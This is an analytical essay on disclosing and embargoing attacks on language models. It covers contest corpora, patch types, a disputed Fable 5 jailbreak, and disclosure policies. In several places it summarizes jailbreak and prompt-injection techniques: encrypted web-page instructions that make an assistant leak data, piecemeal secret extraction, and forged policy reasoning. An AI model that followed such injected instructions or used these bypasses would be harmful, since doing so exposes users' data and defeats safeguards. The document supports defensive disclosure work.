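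At the first Tianfu Cup, Qixun Zhao, a researcher at Qihoo 360, won $200,000 for Chaos, an exploit that could remotely take over an up-to-date iPhone. In 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that the Chinese government had used Chaos to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Slashdot's *How China turned a prize-winning iPhone hack against the Uyghurs*, which quotes the investigation at length, dates the attacks to the roughly two months between Zhao's win and Apple's patch.

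There is strong evidence that attackers used the exploit before it was patched in January 2019. Threatpost notes that both Google and Apple documented this earlier use, although Zhao suggested that attackers had probably used the exploit only after the patch. Some accounts give a later date for the patch. Schneier on Security's *Massive iPhone Hack Targets Uyghurs* (2019), for example, mentions a February 7 update, but that update fixed other flaws from the same wider campaign, which infected iPhones when users visited hacked websites.

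How the exploit got from the contest to the attackers is less clear. MIT Technology Review reported that US government surveillance had independently spotted Chaos in use against Uyghurs and that officials had told Apple. Apple and Google declined to comment. Zhao denied any involvement and said he could not remember who had received the code after his win. Government hackers might have found the same flaw themselves, though it would then be quite a coincidence that their attacks began just after the contest. The evidence does not support the broader claim in Techdirt's *Chinese Government's Hacker Competition Is Being Used To Find Exploits To Wield* (2021) that China took up bug hunting solely to find weapons against Uyghurs.

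Nobody had published Chaos when the attacks began, so keeping it from the public did not protect its victims. The two months would also have fitted inside a normal 90-day embargo. If contest organizers share winning attacks only with selected recipients, any one of them could leak the attacks, and a government may be able to force a recipient to hand them over.

### The backlog of 2026

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that researchers and vendors had recorded more than 100,000 flaws for the year by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but that is still about 1,400 flaws out of 100,000, and vendors cannot be sure in advance which ones.

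Fixes have not kept up with discoveries. VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Only about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix, though some of the others may have been reported recently or fixed without an update to the ledger. Strict disclosure deadlines for a backlog of that size could still make thousands of unpatched flaws public.

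This creates reasons for both shorter and longer deadlines. Silvanovich argues for shorter ones, because attackers with language models are more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo, which makes each day of secrecy less useful. But vendors also have far more flaws to fix. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer manage long discussions with vendors about whether each one is fixed. That is partly why its new rule depends only on the date of the report.

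The vendors that Project Zero consulted also worried that a very short deadline might push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious flaws that had no deadline. They worried, too, that vendors who could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in stages.

Suppose, in the worked example above, that AI helps attackers find secret flaws, so that users lose $4,000 a day before publication instead of $1,000. The best patch date for society then moves from day 60 to day 30. But the vendor would still miss a 30-day deadline by eight days, because patches cost as much as before and its share of the losses after publication has not changed. If AI also halved the cost of developing a patch, the vendor would meet the deadline. Project Zero's plan for 2028 therefore depends on vendors learning to patch much faster by then.

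Disclosure deadlines seem more likely to speed up fixes from large companies than from volunteers. A deadline puts pressure on a company because delaying the fix could lose it sales. A volunteer who maintains a free program has no sales to lose and may have no more time to give. Sending the volunteer a tested patch with the report would probably do more good than setting an earlier publication date.

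## Applying an embargo to attacks on language models

An embargo on a software flaw can naturally end when the vendor releases a patch. An embargo on an attack against a language model rarely has such a clear end, because most fixes make the attack less likely to work without making it impossible. The earlier steps of coordinated disclosure are also harder, starting with finding someone to report the attack to.

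### Where to send a report

If a contest produces a thousand working attacks on several companies' models, the organizers need each company to accept reports, and reporting systems differ widely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them, run by AI developers, security organizations and databases of AI incidents. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations, but only three let people report anonymously. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. A long form puts people off, but a short one can omit details the developer needs to reproduce the attack, such as the version of the model and whether the user reached it through a website or through another company's product.

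It can also be hard to tell which attacks a company wants to hear about. Google's program defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three, and it sends reports of forbidden content to other channels. That may be why Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave count only OpenAI and Anthropic, among the leading developers, as having any concrete way to report jailbreaks (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026). Both companies pay bounties for reports of attacks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

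Personal contacts help less than one might expect. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests many developers' models before release, but the developers still dispute how severe its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes a better experience. His team worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its guard models, reporting the attacks it found and helping the companies fix them. In those projects, the developers had agreed to cooperate before his team found any attacks. Developer-sponsored contests have the same advantage, at least for the sponsors' own models.

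For everyone else, Longpre and a larger group of researchers had already proposed a central office. Their paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) lists three reasons AI flaws go unfixed: researchers have no habit of reporting them, there are few places to report them to, and the law does not protect outsiders who look for them. Under the proposal, described in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), finders would send a standard report to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to every company affected. FLARE-AI, an open-source form, partly implements this. It turns one submission into a machine-readable report and, if the finder wishes, sends it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. This can save organizers from filling in the same form many times, though developers can still ignore the report.

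Contest organizers may also find material that they cannot safely forward. In many places, possessing sexual images of children is a crime whatever the reason, and a contest that stores models' answers could end up holding such images. Only one of the 12 reporting systems included instructions for that case.

### Confirming that it is a flaw

A software engineer can often confirm a flaw by running the exploit once. An attack on a language model may work on only some tries, as thousands of HackAPrompt's entries did. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time and the developer tries it five times, the chance of seeing no success at all is

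0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

One developer in three would then wrongly conclude that the attack does not work. A useful report therefore gives both the number of tries and the number of successes.

The developer may also agree that the attack works but deny that it matters. Longpre and colleagues, drawing partly on an earlier proposal for disclosing AI flaws by Cattell and colleagues (2024), define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is broader than the usual definition in software security because it includes harmful behavior that nobody deliberately provoked. But the developer usually writes the policy, so it can often reject a report by saying that the policy allowed the behavior.

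Such disputes can start within days of a model's release. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Contest organizers can avoid most of these disputes by getting developers to agree before the contest on what counts as a success.

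### What a patch can be

Developers have four main ways to respond to an attack.

| Patch | What the developer does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a string | Rejects the exact text of the attack, or text very close to it | Rewordings, translations and other attacks from the same template |
| Retraining the model | Trains the model to refuse this attack and similar ones | Attacks unlike the training examples; older versions that people still use |
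| Adding or revising a guard model | Trains a classifier to recognize the attack or the harmful answer | Attacks that disguise both; more false alarms |
| Redesigning the system | Removes an ability that the attack needs, such as sending email without the user's approval | Any harm that the model can do with its remaining abilities |

Blocking attack strings is the weakest of these measures, because a language model can reword an attack in seconds. It is still worth doing just before publication, because some attackers will paste a published string unchanged.

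Revising a guard model takes longer. When Anthropic wanted Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests, it rewrote the rules that define forbidden content and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then made new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests. This took several weeks.

Guard models can also miss attacks that they cannot read. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an injection against the AI assistant Grok that hides encrypted instructions in a web page. Researchers believe that safety filters detect only meaningless text, but the assistant later decrypts the instructions, follows them and sends the user's private data to the attacker. The researchers' company reported the flaw in June 2026, and it still worked when journalists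 wrote about it in August.

Redesign might work better against that attack. If Grok could not send data to an address supplied by a web page, it would not leak the data this way even when it followed the hidden instructions. But Grok would be less useful for some legitimate tasks. Redesign does little against most jailbreaks, because the harm lies in the answer, and a chatbot has to be able to answer.

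None of the four patches is likely to stop every version of an attack. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Fixes may also arrive slowly or not at all. Futurism reported that computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University found that a jailbreak technique discovered more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading models. Organizers who promise to wait until an attack "is fixed" could therefore wait indefinitely. They need to specify how low the attack's success rate must be to count as fixed, over how many tries, and on which versions of the model.

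### The Claude Fable 5 shutdown

The best-documented recent fix followed a report that reached the US government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

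On June 12, after learning of Amazon's report, the government imposed export controls on both models, requiring Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the developer checks a report before anyone else acts on it. In this case the order came first, and Anthropic, Amazon and the government then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic concluded that the bypass was minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The company had earlier called the bypass "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog.

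Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure, but even a small increase could affect many people, because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. Suppose users send ten million coding requests a day and 100 of them use the bypass. A classifier that blocks 99% of attacks would stop 99 of those attacks. If it also blocked an extra 0.1% of the harmless requests, it would interrupt about 10,000 of them, or roughly 100 for every attack it stopped.

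These interruptions may have added little security. Requests that Fable 5 blocks go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them. A critic quoted in another post by Willison argued that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. The increase in false alarms supports that argument. When an attack looks just like legitimate work, organizers who insist on a complete patch before publishing are also asking the developer to block some legitimate work.

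The episode also shows a risk of selective sharing. Contest organizers who send attacks to a government may expect it to test them quietly, but it can act on them before anyone has established how serious they are.

### Scoring severity

Anthropic responded to the shutdown by proposing a common measure of how serious a jailbreak is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic calls the draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0, or informational, to CJS-4, or critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four points:

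- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools that they already have.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort, and how little skill with language models, an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, for example. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The Amazon bypass would probably get that rating if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same things.

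Capability gain can fall over time without any patch. Anthropic's example is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a critical software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe that December if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score CJS-0. An embargo on some contest attacks could end for the same reason, once freely available models can do what the attacks unlock.

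The discoverability score can give finders an incentive to publish. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the full score, so publishing an attack can raise its level. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a developer that fixes the highest-scoring jailbreaks first will tend to leave confidential reports until later. Finders may then decide, as software researchers did in the 1990s, that publishing is the quickest way to get a fix.

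The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so organizers would need another one for jailbreaks about biological weapons. In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft. The company has opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

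### One attack, many developers

A software flaw usually affects one vendor's product, although some are in shared code. Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so the finder has to coordinate with all of them. CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure of two jailbreaks in 2025, one named Inception by its finder. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services as vulnerable to Inception, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. CERT/CC rated each jailbreak as low in severity on its own, but was concerned that both worked on so many services with almost the same wording.

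The companies got different amounts of warning before CERT/CC published on April 25. It notified five of them on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, so the first five had 50 days to respond and X had only 17. But restarting the embargo for each new company could delay publication for as long as people kept finding vulnerable models.

CERT/CC wrote that various companies had made statements and changed their services, but it printed only one statement, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek described the problem as a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in its system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The notice lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, although its description names DeepSeek among the vulnerable services. It lists every other company's status as unknown. Someone choosing a chatbot could not have learned from the notice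 which ones were still vulnerable.

Waiting for every developer is unlikely to work either. If each of eight developers has an 80% chance of fixing an attack within 60 days, and they work independently, the chance that all eight finish in time is

0.8⁸ ≈ 17%.

An attack may work even after a developer says it has fixed it. In December 2026 the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported a security researcher's complaint about a jailbreak called Inception, apparently the same one (*Anthropic*, 2026). The researcher said that Anthropic had marked it "resolved", but that the identical prompts worked on Claude again a few days before the company's stock market listing, and that Anthropic had not answered reports about it.

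This is one person's account, and Anthropic may have made the jailbreak much less reliable without stopping it completely. But if the same prompts worked, even the simplest patch, blocking those exact prompts, was missing or had failed. Contest organizers should therefore rerun the attacks themselves before accepting a fix as a reason to end an embargo.

Organizers cannot warn every firm that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, but many firms use a copy run by a hosting company instead, and organizers can identify the largest hosts. A host can put a guard model in front of every copy it runs, so warning a few hosts during an embargo could protect many firms. These guard models would not stop a malicious user who has downloaded the open-weight model.

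### Transluce's 60-day policy

Some AI evaluators have started to write their own disclosure rules. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, issued one of the most detailed sets in August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats two classes of flaw differently.

Transluce reserves the term "security vulnerability" for a reproducible flaw that meets three conditions: people widely agree that the behavior is undesirable, malicious users could soon do real harm with it, and a specific technical fix is feasible. The class includes ordinary software vulnerabilities and a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and jailbreaks that help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix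 the problem. If the flaw may affect other models, Transluce may also warn their developers and the companies that host them.

Everything else is a "behavioral flaw", which includes flattery, deception, manipulation and hate speech. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of these. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable period, and whether secrecy would protect the public. For instance, a company cannot quickly patch a chatbot's general tendency to flatter people, and attackers gain little from reading about it, but customers can use the information to choose a different chatbot.

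Most contest attacks would be easy to sort under this policy. A prompt injection that makes an email assistant leak messages is a security vulnerability if the developer can fix it, and a role-play that produces insults is a behavioral flaw. Universal jailbreaks are harder to sort. Transluce calls them security vulnerabilities, but they may fail its third condition because developers often have no specific fix for them. The policy would be clearer if that condition required only a feasible way to reduce the harm.

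Transluce also lists five exceptions:

1. Information hazards: it may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as ones that would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. It may still give the developer more detail than it gives the public.
2. Evaluation integrity: it may keep back some attack strings so that it can check whether a fix works.
3. Uncooperative developers: it may give no advance notice to developers that have no reasonable disclosure policy protecting researchers, or that have a pattern of retaliating against them.
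4. Binding agreements: a nondisclosure agreement may prevent it from following the policy, in which case it will try to follow the policy's spirit.
5. Privacy: it may remove sensitive personal information.

The first exception applies especially to open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. This is almost the reverse of software practice, where Project Zero and CERT/CC publish unpatched flaws once the deadline passes. The difference makes sense for jailbreaks that help with weapons, because people who learn of an unpatched flaw in their browser can switch to another, but they cannot protect themselves from a stranger who has jailbroken a model at home. The argument is weaker for injections, because a firm that learns its email assistant is vulnerable can switch it off.

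The fourth exception could matter most in practice, because evaluators often need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer can ask for secrecy in return. Transluce would then be least bound by its policy when it had the closest access to a model.

### When waiting helps

An embargo reduces harm only if something changes while it lasts. In the earlier example, publishing a universal jailbreak that kept working for 24 months on open-weight models caused $2.4 million of harm and prevented $200,000. If organizers wait 60 days but nobody can patch copies of the models, the jailbreak still works for about 22 months after publication, and the harm falls only to $2.2 million. The weak injection against a closed model caused $20,000 of harm. A patch during the embargo that stopped 99% of attempts would cut that to $200, provided attackers did not try more often or reword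 the injection.

Organizers can test whether a patch has achieved this by using Transluce's idea of withholding some strings. They could split the winning attacks in half, keeping near-copies in the same half, send the developer only one half, and rerun both after the fix. Suppose 40% of runs in each half succeeded before the fix. If the rate falls to 1% for the attacks the developer saw but only to 30% for the others, the developer has mostly learned to block particular attacks, and publishing the withheld half would still be dangerous. If both rates fall to 1%, publication is much safer, at least for that version of that model.

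Organizers still need a deadline, or a developer could put off publication indefinitely by failing the test. If the attacks still work at the deadline, the organizers can withhold the strings and publish only the model's name and how often the attacks succeed.

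## Contests that published their attacks

HackAPrompt's organizers considered giving AI companies a period of private access to the attacks but decided against it, and put the whole corpus online in 2023. The online game Tensor Trust, SaTML's 2024 contest, and LLMail-Inject have also published large collections. Before the first attack arrived, the organizers of all four already planned to publish, so they could choose goals and write rules with publication in mind.

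| | HackAPrompt | Tensor Trust | SaTML 2024 | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Make a model print a phrase or reveal a key | Make a model say "access granted" | Extract a six-character secret | Make an assistant send an email |
| Published | 601,757 prompts | 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defenses (first release) | 137,063 conversations and 44 defenses | 461,640 submissions, 208,095 of them distinct |
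| License | None named in the datasheet | None named in the consent form | MIT | MIT |
| Removed | Nothing | Rule-breaking entries, slurs, common names | Nothing reported | Participants' names |

### What the organizers released

HackAPrompt's corpus has two datasets, one of prompts that competitors tried in an online playground and one of prompts they chose to submit, with one prompt for each of up to ten challenges. In the playground, 7.7% of 560,161 prompts worked, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 submitted prompts. The submitted prompts did better because people tested them first. Pooling the datasets gives a success rate of 13%, which describes neither, so a HackAPrompt success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it comes from.

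Publishing only the playground data would have done little to keep successful attacks from the public. Those data look less dangerous, but they contain 43,295 successful prompts, more than the 34,641 in the submissions, and the success labels make them easy to find. The loss to researchers would have been greater, since only the submissions link several prompts to the same entrant. The tables in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* and its datasheet disagree, and the datasheet puts the number of submitted prompts at 58,257, so it is safer to count the rows directly.

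In Tensor Trust, each player guards an imaginary bank account with instructions that tell a model to grant access only to someone with the right code. Other players try to break in and steal the money. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins et al., 2023) published both the attacks and the defenses, with the model's responses and timestamps. Players could read every attack on their own account and reused the best ones against others, so many people already had copies of the most effective attacks when the dataset came out. One trick, based on a rare piece of text that confused GPT-3.5 Turbo, spread through the game within weeks.

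*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando et al., 2024) describes a contest in which teams built defenses to protect a secret, then attacked each other's defenses. All 44 accepted defenses failed at least once. Attackers extracted the secret in 5,461 conversations, or 4% of the total, but those conversations began with only 1,548 distinct messages because teams reused attacks that worked. The dataset also includes longer exchanges, which HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust did not allow. Attackers sent four or more messages in 15% of the successful conversations, compared with about 6% of the unsuccessful ones. Testing a defense only on single messages would miss these attacks.

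Publishing the defenses may help attackers less than it seems. The most successful teams had worked out how the defenses operated just by probing them, as the intruders in Swire's example learn where the pits are.

LLMail-Inject's organizers released the most complete package, including the contest software, the fake mailbox and four of the five types of defense they had used. They withheld a commercial Microsoft classifier but published its verdict on every submission, which Abdelnabi and colleagues point out lets outsiders recompute the results without it. This is a useful compromise for organizers whose sponsors will not release a product, but an attacker could use the hundreds of thousands of verdicts to train an imitation of the classifier and practice attacks on it.

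### Consent, ownership and licenses

Organizers need participants' permission to publish what they wrote, and the organizers of the four contests asked for it in different ways. Tensor Trust had the clearest consent form. In it, the researchers told players that they planned to release all submissions, with times and random identifiers that group each player's entries, but without internet addresses or browser details. They also asked players not to enter real financial passwords in the game, which is about robbing banks. The researchers asked their university whether the project needed ethics approval, and it did not.

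SaTML's notice was a single sentence in the rules and the chat interface. By using the interface, participants accepted that the organizers could use their conversations for research and "potentially" open-source them. Publication would therefore not surprise anyone who had read the notice, though they couldn't know from it which details would appear.

LLMail-Inject's participants kept ownership of their entries but gave Microsoft broad rights to use them, including in advertising, for no payment beyond the prizes. The rules also required each entry to be the participant's own original work. Contestants often borrow attacks from the internet and from each other, and they can't license text that belongs to someone else. A lawsuit over a pasted prompt seems unlikely, but the rule makes the person who pasted it responsible.

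SaTML and LLMail-Inject both released their data under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the data as long as they keep the copyright notice. The license does not forbid misuse, but it probably adds very little risk, because criminals would ignore a research-only license, while companies that build guard models would have to obey it. HackAPrompt's datasheet describes the data as free and available online but names no license, which would concern a company's lawyers more than an attacker.

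### Cleaning the data

HackAPrompt's organizers published their data exactly as collected. They knew that the prompts contained inappropriate language but had not read them all. One of their arguments for publication was that the dataset contains no harmful content, which their checks were not thorough enough to support. The claim is probably true of dangerous instructions, since nobody was asking for any, but less likely to be true of insults.

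During the game, Tensor Trust's researchers used OpenAI's moderation software to flag possible violations, reviewed some of the flagged messages by hand, and banned a few players. Some people had been cursing at models that denied them access. Before publication, the researchers searched for banned words, checked the matches to find more words to search for, and removed common names and terms used in hate speech.

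This kind of cleaning can remove evidence. If an attack works partly because it is abusive, a filter for abuse deletes it, and researchers who use the remaining data may conclude that such attacks are rare. Toyer and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think the effect was small. Organizers can help readers judge the effect by publishing how many entries they deleted and how many of those had succeeded.

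LLMail-Inject relied mainly on its rules, which banned offensive, violent or illegal content. The organizers saw no such content but do not guarantee that there is none. The rules also excluded entries with messages that might "reflect negatively on the goodwill of Microsoft", with Microsoft as the only judge. There is no sign that the company used this clause to hide an embarrassing attack. But a sponsor whose products are among the targets shouldn't have that power, because outsiders cannot tell what a published corpus leaves out.

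The organizers of these contests didn't have to handle large amounts of dangerous or illegal material, because they didn't ask for any. If a contest rewards people for extracting weapons instructions or sexual images, its organizers have to decide before it starts what they will store, who may look at it and what they must delete immediately.

### How the organizers justified the risk

The organizers of the two 2023 collections argued mainly that attackers could already get similar attacks elsewhere. HackAPrompt's organizers pointed to the many jailbreaks online and concluded that their data added no significant new vulnerability. They had also told their sponsors before the contest that they would publish the data. One sponsor was OpenAI, which made two of the three target models.

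The paper's claim about novelty is somewhat at odds with the rest of the paper, which catalogues 29 techniques and reports discovering a new one. It also explains that attackers could replace the harmless phrase with a request for hateful text. But the new technique is less alarming than it sounds. ChatGPT tended to keep writing after printing the phrase, which did not count as a success, so competitors filled its input until it had room for only a few more words. This works in a contest to make the model print a short phrase, but it is not much use to someone who wants a long set of instructions.

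Toyer and colleagues made the same argument more carefully. They had adapted attacks from the game to work on real products, which they named in their paper after telling the providers as a courtesy. They reasoned that a real attacker would get more from public jailbreak websites, which kept up with the latest models, than from a paper with examples from September 2023. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend this comparison between publication and the attacker's best alternative. Toyer and colleagues also looked for real applications on which to test the game's injections, and found that simple attacks usually worked, so attackers didn't need the sophisticated ones.

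That reasoning was good in 2023 but gets weaker as models improve. If a new model resists every attack on the public websites, an attack that works on it is much more valuable, and the contest may be the only place to get it.

The two later collections include explicit risk statements. Debenedetti and colleagues accept that people could use their data to develop stronger attacks or to train a model that breaks defenses automatically. They published because they judged the risks to be very limited, given the data's narrow focus, and smaller than the benefits to researchers. LLMail-Inject warns that its dataset explains successful strategies and may help people attack deployed systems, but argues that the risk is limited because the attacks target a simulated email program.

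Abdelnabi and colleagues add weak evidence that publishing attacks helps. After the first phase of the contest they strengthened the defenses, and in the second phase nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defenses were on. But the organizers already had the first-phase attacks, so they could have made the same improvements without publishing the attacks. They also changed six things at once, including the classifiers and the model's instructions, and say they can't tell how much each change contributed.

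### Whether harmless goals made the attacks safe

All four contests used toy goals, which do no damage when an attack succeeds. These goals kept the stored answers harmless. They also made the data better for research, because a program can check whether a model printed a phrase or sent an email to the right address. The organizers didn't need a judge to decide whether an answer was harmful, so they avoided most of the judging errors that distort other success rates. A few errors remain. For example, if a SaTML team extracted one character of the secret in each of six conversations, only the last one counts as a success in the data.

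Toyer and colleagues tested how easily someone could adapt attacks from the game to another goal. They chose jokes about Kim Jong Un, which ChatGPT, Claude and Bard all refused to tell when asked directly. They adapted three attacks from the game that had shown some promise. One worked reliably on all three chatbots, but the other two did no better than a block of irrelevant text. With more effort, the researchers combined material from the game with their own jailbreaks and obtained bomb-making instructions from Bing Chat and Notion AI.

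In 2023, a contest's toy goal gave some protection because an attacker needed skill and patience to adapt the attack to a harmful goal. A language model can now do much of that work, as LLMail-Inject showed by using one to rewrite attack emails so that they aimed to delete calendar entries.

Simulated tools also protected people while LLMail-Inject was running, because no entry could reach a real person's inbox. To find out whether the attacks depended on the simulation, the organizers gave them unchanged to a simulated coding agent that was analyzing a data file and could also send email. The attacks worked 37% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 58% in the original email setting. The change of setting stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, a modest safety margin.

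Attacks on older models are safer to publish if newer models resist them. HackAPrompt's organizers reran some of the contest's successful prompts and found that those written for ChatGPT did poorly even against an updated version of ChatGPT. Flan-T5, an open-weight model, had not changed, and about 90% of the prompts that had worked against it still did. This difference between closed and open-weight models matters for embargoes, and it appeared within months.

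Newer models do not resist everything, though. LLMail-Inject's participants attacked GPT-4o-mini and a small open-weight model called Phi-3. When the organizers replayed attacks on models that had not been in the contest, 47% worked on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5. Suppose an attacker picks five of the replayed attacks at random, and each has an independent 22.8% chance of working on GPT-5. The chance that at least one works is

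1 − 0.772⁵ ≈ 73%.

The real figure would be lower if the five were near-copies of each other, because near-copies tend to fail together. Even so, an attacker could get past a model newer than the contest without inventing a new attack.

### What the restrictions cost researchers

These same results show why the data are valuable. Fewer than 5% of attacks in earlier tests succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but 32% of the LLMail-Inject attacks did. The earlier tests used a few fixed templates, which a defense can learn to recognize without becoming much safer. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, by the security company HiddenLayer, describes downloading a public dataset as a typical way to test a defense, so a better public dataset can expose weaknesses that many developers would otherwise miss. Researchers have also used several of these collections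 to train defenses.

Abdelnabi and colleagues say that publishing their attacks carries limited risk because the data have a narrow focus, and in the same paper they recommend the data because the attacks carry over to other models and tasks. Both claims are partly true, but they are in tension, because the more an attack carries over, the more useful it is to attackers as well as defenders. Harmless stored answers and fake mailboxes reduce the danger with almost no loss to research, while narrow goals and outdated targets reduce it largely by making the attacks less relevant to real systems.

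The drawback of a narrow goal is clearest in the SaTML data. Because the secret had six characters, winning teams asked for it one character at a time, or in a code that the defenders' filters did not recognize. Defenders can learn a lot from these attacks about protecting a password or an account number, but less about preventing a chatbot from giving medical misinformation, where there is no exact string to protect. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that many of the attacks and defenses were built for six-character strings and may not represent other tasks. LLMail-Inject has a similar limit, since nearly all of its attacks are attempts to make an assistant send one particular email. The organizers chose this because several goals would have left them with too few attacks on each combination of model and defense.

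A contest with toy goals also reveals little about whether a model will help someone build a weapon. Organizers who want to study that have to collect more dangerous records, and the main defense for publishing these four collections would not apply to those records.

### Releases with fewer safeguards

The public red-teaming event at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, was closer to real misuse. About 2,200 people tried to make models from eight AI companies produce false or harmful answers, or reveal hidden information such as a credit card number. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence, one of the organizers, published a report and more than 17,000 conversations from the event in April 2024.

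The delay of about eight months was far longer than Project Zero's 90 days. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models, which made the conversations less useful to attackers. Outside researchers also got their evidence late, when many users were leaving the models it described.

In the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which began in 2019, entrants received working malicious programs and altered them until machine-learning detectors classified them as safe. The organizers then ran the altered files on isolated computers to check that they still behaved the same way. A winning entry was therefore malware that a detector would miss, and anyone who obtained the file could use it unchanged. The published material was mostly code for the target detectors and winners' descriptions of their methods. This resembles publishing attack techniques while withholding the attack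 strings. The approach suits malware fairly well because security companies already have plenty of malicious files to which they can apply a published method.

OpenAI took the opposite approach with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that can run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. It announced a $500,000 contest on August 5, 2025, the day it released the model, Infosecurity Magazine reported. More than 5,900 people joined, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by the German research center MCML.

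The contest instructions, preserved in *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), let each team submit up to five problems. Each problem went into a dataset on Kaggle, the website that hosted the contest. The dataset stayed private until the deadline on August 26. This stopped competitors from copying each other, but it was not an embargo to protect users. Judging began the day after the deadline, so findings could become public before anyone had assessed how serious they were.

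The contest's public record is therefore scattered, with each team's findings, write-up and code in its own place. Unit420's *GPT-OSS-20B Red-Teaming Submission*, for example, is a code repository that holds one team's findings files. Some entries describe attacks that could be useful elsewhere. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* (ndurner), by a fellow entrant, highlights one that got past the model's rules by adding forged reasoning about an invented policy, and links to the full write-up.

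The scoring encouraged teams to publish more than attack strings. To get full marks for reproducibility, a team had to provide software that demonstrated the problem automatically across variations. The top mark in an optional score for code went to a well-documented, ready-to-use package that other people had widely adopted during the contest. Such software helps a developer test the next model, but it also lets an attacker use the attack without understanding it. By the earlier comparison of strings and templates, this kind of release stays useful longest.

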